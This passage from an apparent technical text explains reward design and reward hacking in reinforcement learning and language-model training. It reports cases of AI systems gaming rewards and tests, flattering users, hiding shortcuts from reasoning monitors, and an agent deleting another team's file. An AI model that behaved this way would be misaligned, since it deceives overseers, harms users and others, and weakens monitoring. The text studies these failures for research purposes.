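In general, if staying parked earns 0, the car has to complete (crash penalty / reward for arriving) trips per crash to break even, so

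distance per crash = (completed trips per crash + 0.5) × length of trip

where the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip that ends in the crash. The designer can also use this formula in reverse. To demand no more than one crash per million kilometres, the break-even point has to be 99,999.5 completed trips per crash. Those trips earn 9,999,950 points, so the crash penalty has to be about 10 million, or 200,000 times the original one.

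Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine papers and compared the results with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States would score higher by driving than by parking. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, but unreported collisions are unlikely to explain such a large gap for the other eight.

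Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which makes such penalties easier to judge. If a completed trip earns 100 points and is worth $10, a crash penalty of 10 million points equals $1 million. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, so the penalty corresponds to about a 9% chance of a death in each crash.

One objection is that huge penalties for crashing teach an agent not to move. Early in training, the agent crashes constantly, so it correctly learns that staying parked is better and then gets no practice. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward should still define the task correctly, and that the designer should solve the learning problem separately. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty, as a temporary form of shaping, and raise it to its true value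 as the agent improves.

The formula shows how fast the penalty could rise as the car improves. A car that crashes every 100 km completes 9.5 trips per crash, so driving beats parking only if the penalty is below 950. At one crash per 10,000 km, the limit is 99,950. Knox and colleagues did not test raising the penalty this way, and an agent that crashes once in a million kilometres has very few crashes to learn from. Still, their reply shows that the objection is about how to train the agent and does not justify a reward that tolerates a crash every 10 km.

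### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The second check uses one pair of runs at a time. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended it to many pairs with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the alignment score that some participants saw when tuning the lunar lander's weights. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, or pairs of gambles between trajectories, and the designer compares these rankings with the returns:

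σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person has a preference, and Y is the number of pairs with different returns where the person has none. The measure is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties.

Suppose a car's owner ranks four options from best to worst, as in the table below. The four options form six pairs. The columns give each option's expected return under three crash penalties, with a reward of 100 for arriving and 0 for staying parked.

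| Option | Penalty of 50 | No penalty | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive safely | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrive with 90% probability, otherwise crash | 85 | 90 | −10 |
| Crash for certain | −50 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Pairs in the same order (P) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Pairs in the opposite order (Q) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pairs with equal returns only (X) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.67** | **0.55** | **1** |

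With a penalty of 50, the only error is ranking a 10% risk of crashing above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without a penalty, that error remains and staying parked and crashing have equal returns, so the coefficient is (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5), or 0.55.

Removing the crash penalty lowers the score by only 0.12, because the coefficient counts pairs and ignores how serious each error is. The penalty of 1,000 gets a perfect score, even though its indifference point is one crash per 105 km. To expose this fault, the designer would have to add a smaller gamble to the list of options, such as a 1-in-1,000 risk of crashing that the owner would still refuse. The coefficient tests only the options on the list, so it complements the indifference-point test but doesn't replace it.

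One advantage of the coefficient is that it stays the same when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

They recommend ranking trajectories that show very different behaviour, for example by collecting them from partly trained agents with different reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, although a task with more reward terms may need more. In one study, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions for this task. On average, they chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The rankings came from the task metric, so the study did not test the effect of mistakes in a real expert's rankings.

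Other researchers have used the coefficient to save training time and to compare methods. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) discards low-scoring reward functions before training, because a full run takes about ten days. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) scores reward functions for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and driving on 500 trajectories per task, collected while training agents on the true reward. These agents have no incentive to exploit loopholes in other reward functions, so a high score on their trajectories is weak evidence that a reward function has no loopholes.

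### Checks during training

Training can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put on the list. The simplest precaution is to plot the task metric next to the return. If only the return rises, as for the circling cyclist, the reward is probably flawed, and if both stay low, the agent is probably not learning. Of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and most of those eight compared trained policies on other measures but not on return. Readers therefore can't tell whether frequent collisions came from poor training or from a reward that favoured them.

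When an agent does something odd, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing that run's return with the return of a run that is as similar as possible but lacks the odd behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot with no rear bumper reverses through the lobby and knocks into someone. It takes 10 steps and registers no collision, so it earns 10 − 1 = 9. In the corrected run, it waits five steps for the person to pass and earns 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. The reward has a loophole because the bad run earns more.

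Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes of this kind in the driving papers, and they suspect that trial and error had already removed them. Loopholes that remain may be harder to notice. One team's agent, for example, took worse racing lines than it could have because its reward kept it near the centre of the track.

### Whether more capable agents exploit rewards more

A reward that works for one agent may fail for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic tests of this. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained neural networks of different sizes on these rewards, and scored each agent on the true objective. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

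| Environment | Proxies tested | True objective got worse | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (an Atari game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward but did worse on the true objective. In four of these, the drop came suddenly at a certain size. Increasing capability in other ways could also do harm. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true score for one proxy, even though larger networks had not.

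One of the sudden shifts occurred in a task where cars join a highway from a side road. The true objective was a short average journey, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the side road. Suppose merging slows all 21 cars to 22 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 20 continue at 25, the average speed rises to 23.8, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

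A designer could easily have missed this kind of failure. In most cases, the proxy and the true objective had a strong positive correlation across runs, even among trained agents that exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

These experiments show that the problem can happen, but they don't show how common it is, because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves. The meaning of "true objective" is also debatable in some cases. For example, the larger insulin networks lowered the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the treatment cost more.

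Later experiments with language models have given mixed results on whether larger models hack more. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8% of cases, while base models with 7 to 8 billion hacked in 45% to 50%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which varied both model size and reward design, found that larger models hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of about 12%.

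*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with a weak grader, and checked their answers with a separate panel of graders. The panel rated the larger models' answers higher. But the share of criteria that the weak grader credited and the panel rejected grew during training, at a similar rate for all three sizes.

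*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between reward and true performance. It has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a data-file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passes. Hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

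All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on these than on the visible ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, since an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails also has a gap. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, such as an agent that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

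These results are compatible if greater capability helps a model both find exploits and do the task properly. Whether it hacks then depends partly on how much reward it can earn without exploits. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this explanation with a direct test. In its coding experiments, hacking receded during training and then returned. It returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and lower limits had a stronger effect. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never went back to hacking.

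Seeing little hacking early in training is weak evidence that a model won't hack later. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and noted when hacks first made up at least half of a model's answers. A model that hacked more at the start didn't necessarily reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, as did sampling more answers per problem.

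Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when hacking will take over under other settings. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs with the target settings. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that allowed training to continue almost twice as long before hacking took over. But the simulator needs examples of the hack and a way to detect it, so it can't predict hacking through a loophole that nobody has found.

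### What testing cannot show

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is safe however the agent changes during training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

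J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is *unhackable* if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks any two of the eight possible sets of rooms to clean in the opposite order to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

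The proxy that omits only the kitchen stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and no other room, its proxy and true returns are both 0.5. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, its proxy return falls to 0.4 but its true return rises to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same return, some small change in these frequencies raises one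 return and lowers the other. Because the set includes every policy, adjusting the action probabilities can produce that change.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because the agent can still adjust its policy slightly in every direction. Any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy, with one small exception that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. But a neural network's probabilities can vary continuously, so training is not limited to a finite set of policies that a designer could check one by one.

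An imperfect reward can still be harmless under the theorem. The bad pair of policies may differ by a trivial amount, or training may never reach it. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change but earns no reward for it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and note that people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

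The theorem means that no number of successful comparisons can prove a simplified reward safe for every policy. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend training a policy with learned rewards in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying it.

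## Combining several rewards when training language models

Developers rarely train a language model for one quality at a time. An answer to a coding question should be correct, follow the requested format, be no longer than necessary, read well and avoid helping with anything dangerous. Each quality becomes a reward term, often with its own grader. The developer then has to choose terms and weights, as the delivery robot's designer did, and weighted sums have the same limits here.

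Weights are also harder to interpret here, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and good formatting earns another 0.1, so correctness seems to matter ten times as much. The model writes eight answers to each of three problems, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are well formatted:

| Problem | Right answers | Effect of being right on the update | Effect of good formatting on the update |
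|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | none | 2.0 |
| Medium | 4 of 8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 0 of 8 | none | 2.0 |

The last two columns give the difference in reward after GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread. On the medium problem, formatting has a tenth of the effect of correctness, as intended. On the easy and hard problems, the answers are all right or all wrong, so formatting determines the whole update, and dividing by the spread makes that update as large as one based on correctness. This does little harm on the easy problem, but on the hard one the model learns to write well-formatted wrong answers.

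A reward term's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within a group. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on a small budget, Verma (2026) advises developers to log each term separately and check how much it contributes.

### A reward for user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

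OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

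A new term can have this effect even if nobody touches the existing weights. Suppose the primary grader gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' approval is 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval has a weight of w, the frank answer earns 0.8 + 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer wins as soon as w is above 0.4, although the primary signal still has a weight of 1. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not disclose its own.)

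OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not report training a version without the feedback reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that reward.

The tests before release had mostly looked good, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The thumbs ratings are the same kind of data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well. The Gran Turismo team avoided this problem because lap times did not depend on the reward. OpenAI's best independent evidence came from its expert testers, some of whom felt the model's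 behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good.

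### Goblins

A reward can also favour something that nobody meant to measure. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI's system prompt for it described a playful and enthusiastic mentor.

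After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming at the time. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI checked where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

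The system prompt explained part of the difference. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. It also doesn't prove that the grader rewarded the words themselves, since a playful answer deserves a higher Nerdy score and may also be more likely to contain a goblin. The distinction matters little for training, because when a response gets a single reward, the algorithm reinforces all the words in it, including any that merely tend to appear in good answers.

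Even a slight advantage can add up over many updates. Suppose goblins appear in one response in 1,000, and each update raises the odds by 1%. After 500 updates, they appear in about 13% of responses.

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins did not stay there. As mentions increased with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Behaviour learned in one situation often spreads to others, and OpenAI's reuse of its models' output probably helped it along in this case:

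1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
3. Developers use some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model still more likely to mention goblins.

OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

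Because of this loop, removing a faulty reward may not remove the behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against the habit to the prompt for its coding agent, Codex.

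The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. OpenAI compared scores and tracked the words during training, but did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward. The habit lasted so long partly because its consequences were trivial. No test score dropped, and OpenAI noticed only because users and employees complained about the model's style.

### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

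The simplest grader for factual questions gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to bluff. If somebody asks for a stranger's birthday, guessing a random date scores 1/365 on average. "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward however unsure the model is.

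The remedy is to subtract k points for a wrong answer while still giving 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average. This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
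|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

This is the same calculation as the indifference point for the self-driving car, with "I don't know" in place of staying parked. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can learn to be bold or cautious as the situation requires. They also want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties. As long as the leading benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, a model trained to admit it may fall in the rankings.

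OpenAI's post about the paper gives an example from two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score without a penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the other model, although it is wrong almost three times as often. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini does far worse, and both models would score below one that never answered.

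The penalty also gives GRPO a training signal when none of the model's responses are correct. If a model answers a hard question wrongly seven times and says "I don't know" once, all eight responses get 0 under the simple grader, and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, "I don't know" scores above the group's average, so training makes it more likely. This works only if the model occasionally says "I don't know".

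Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *TruthRL*, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. They report that their method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning across four sets of knowledge questions.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model state its confidence q along with each answer. The reward is

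c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly, and it still benefits from being right more often. Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the first c, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. In their experiments, confidence became much more accurate and the answers were no less often correct, whereas ordinary training made confidence less accurate.

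During training, a penalty for wrong answers can discourage a model from attempting problems it could learn to solve. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and abstaining earns 0, a model that solves a type of problem 10% of the time earns −0.8 on average per attempt. It may learn to abstain before it learns to solve the problem, like the car that learns to stay parked. As with the car, the remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it later.

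### Rewards that wrong answers can earn

Verma trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. With a reward for correctness alone, the agent's progress stalled, and correctness could not distinguish an agent that looked things up from one that guessed from memory. So Verma combined five terms in a weighted sum:

- correctness, as the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1 (a measure called F1)
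- grounding, a reward for answers that the retrieved passages support
- cost, a penalty for the number of searches
- redundancy, a penalty for repeating similar searches
- action validity, a penalty for malformed search commands

At step 500 of training, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with responses so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

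Verma's explanation is that an agent can earn four of the five reward terms whether or not its answer is correct. It can copy a phrase from the first passage it finds, which counts as grounded, and avoid the penalty for further searches. Verma describes the hacking agent as busy, but by step 1,000 it was making only about one search per question, which suggests that it had mainly learned to search less.

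The fix is to pay the other terms only when the answer is correct:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

Each term in the brackets includes its weight, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The factor in front of the brackets acts as a gate that is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma prefers this smooth gate to a strict one because a partly correct answer still gets some credit for good searching.

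This example shows how the gate changes the comparison between two invented policies. Grounding has a weight of 0.5, each search subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and every answer is either fully right or fully wrong. We assume a policy's grounding and number of searches are the same in both cases.

| | Thorough | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3 | 1 |
| Correct answers | 40% | 30% |
| Grounding score | 0.6 | 0.9 |
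| Reward from the plain sum | 0.55 | **0.70** |
| Reward with the gate | **0.44** | 0.39 |

The quick policy scores higher under the plain sum, and the thorough one scores higher under the gated reward. But the gate does not guarantee that the more accurate policy wins. If the quick policy were right 35% of the time, it would get a gated reward of 0.45 and beat the thorough one again. In this example, the quick policy wins under the plain sum whenever its accuracy is above 15%, and under the gated reward only when its accuracy is above about 34%. Verma's claim that gating leaves being right as the only path to a higher reward is too strong. An agent that is sometimes right can still give up a little accuracy for better scores on the other terms, so the weights on those terms still need to be small.

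The gate also switches off penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that is going to be wrong can search 30 times without losing reward. If the penalties on a correct answer add up to more than about 1.37, that answer earns less than 0 and the agent would earn more by being wrong. Gating penalties this way would be unacceptable for safety, because a coding agent that deletes someone's files should lose reward whether or not it finishes its task.

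Verma addresses this in a later chapter about agents that use websites, where penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and endless repetition always apply. Rewards for progress count only when a program confirms that the state of the website has changed, and rewards for efficiency count only after success or confirmed progress. Verma reports that agents rewarded separately for each step would fill in form fields forever and never submit the form, while a strict gate on everything left agents that always failed with nothing to learn from. Verma describes the same problem with the search agent. If almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the other reward terms cannot help.

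Verma's follow-up experiments support the gate less strongly than the account of the collapse does. An agent trained without the gate did worse but survived, so the plain sum does not always lead to collapse. An agent trained on F1 alone did collapse and made many useless searches, which suggests the extra terms were useful. Of the runs meant to test individual terms, the one without grounding ran out of memory, the one without the search cost was paused, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started.

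The measurements are also noisy. Verma's early tests used about 36 questions from each set. In two later tests with 500 questions per set, the final agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma could not explain the gap. Verma estimates that confirming a difference of five percentage points between two training methods takes about 16 runs of each. The argument for gating therefore depends more on the arithmetic of the reward than on the size of any measured improvement.

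### Equal weights for three kinds of quality

Verma argues that correctness should dominate the other terms, but Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) got their best results with equal weights in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. An automated framework with 38 metrics scored each diagram on whether it followed the rules of the notation, was easy for people to understand, and matched the description. They tested six reward functions on each model, with and without prior fine-tuning and with and without a constraint on the output format, for 48 configurations.

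Equal weights consistently beat weights that emphasised one kind of quality. Giving one kind extra weight did not improve that quality, and sometimes the model collapsed into producing a narrow range of poor diagrams.

Raising the weight on one reward term while keeping the others fixed can't lower that term's score under the optimal policy. Suppose policy A is optimal when the term has a weight of 1, and policy B is optimal when the weight is 2. A's total reward is at least as high as B's under the first weight, and B's is at least as high as A's under the second. Both can be true only if B scores at least as well as A on that term. If the term's score falls in practice, the reward function alone can't explain the drop. Either training failed to find the optimal policy, or the policy it found does not carry over to new inputs.

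The results do not contradict Verma's, because the two projects had different aims. For a search agent, a short search is worthless if the answer is wrong. A good process diagram needs all three kinds of quality, and none is just a means to another. The diagram reward also had a gate, since an output that the software could not turn into a valid diagram earned zero or a negative reward.

Setting that reward to a negative value instead of zero made no measurable difference for Llama, but it was essential for Qwen because it helped keep the model from producing the same template for every description. Llama also needed earlier fine-tuning, while Qwen did about as well without it and matched the descriptions better. Choices that looked minor had effects as large as the decision to use reinforcement learning at all, and Rombach and colleagues conclude that developers have to test such choices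 on the model they are training.

### Normalising each reward separately

When GRPO adds up the rewards before normalising them, it can lose information about how many goals an answer met. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns 0 in total and the other earns 1, GRPO normalises the rewards to −1 and +1. It produces the same values if the totals are 0 and 2, so meeting both goals gets no more reinforcement than meeting one.

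In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead normalise each reward within the group before adding them up. In the first case, the two answers differ on only one reward, so their totals are −1 and +1. In the second, they differ on both, so their totals are −2 and +2. A final step rescales the totals across all the prompts in the batch, which keeps the second difference larger than the first. In tests on tool use, mathematics and coding, GDPO did better than GRPO on both correctness and constraints such as format and length.

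Verma tried normalising each reward separately for the search agent and got worse results, probably because normalisation gives every term the same spread. Correctness then has no more influence than the penalty for redundant searches, whatever range the designer gave it. With five equally weighted terms that vary independently, correctness would account for only a fifth of the variance in the total. Normalising each reward can also magnify trivial differences, such as a few extra tokens, just as GRPO does when scores are nearly equal.

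A developer can make correctness the priority again by applying weights after normalisation. Liu and colleagues found that weights may not be enough when one goal is much easier than another, because the model optimises for the easier one. In that case, they recommend giving the easier reward only when the answer meets the harder goal. This is close to Verma's gate, so GDPO and gating can be combined. GDPO stops different reward combinations from getting the same update, and gating prevents the model from earning the easier reward with a wrong answer.

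### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google mistakenly applied its shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model lost reward when its reasoning mentioned a shortcut.

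Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Tracking only the terms would therefore have made the penalty appear to work. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

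If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut favours concealment. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns the same reward 40% of the time, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. Without the penalty, the shortcut would earn 1 either way, so the model would gain nothing by hiding it. The penalty leaves the reward for an unmentioned shortcut unchanged, so the model does best by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it.

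Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To reduce the hacking itself, a developer has to close the loophole or penalise the shortcut where it appears in the solution.

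### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began reporting in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

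| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Small differences between models' rates mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

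Models from the same developer also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 4 Neon about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates therefore depend on how a developer trains each model, but they do not show which part of the training made the difference. An improvement could come from better rewards, different data, more secure training environments or a stronger model that needs fewer shortcuts.

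Any such figure leaves out undetected cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cheating with a language model that reviews everything an agent thought and did, and checks this monitor against examples of cheating that people identified. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A monitor that relies partly on written reasoning would miss more cases if training had taught the monitored model not to mention its shortcuts, as happened in Google's run.

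## Methods that replace manual tuning

Several methods remove the need to set reward weights by hand, but a person still has to supply comparisons between runs, example environments, limits on unwanted behaviour or a score that defines success, depending on the method. These inputs are often easier to provide than weights, but they can also be wrong.

### Fitting weights to preferences

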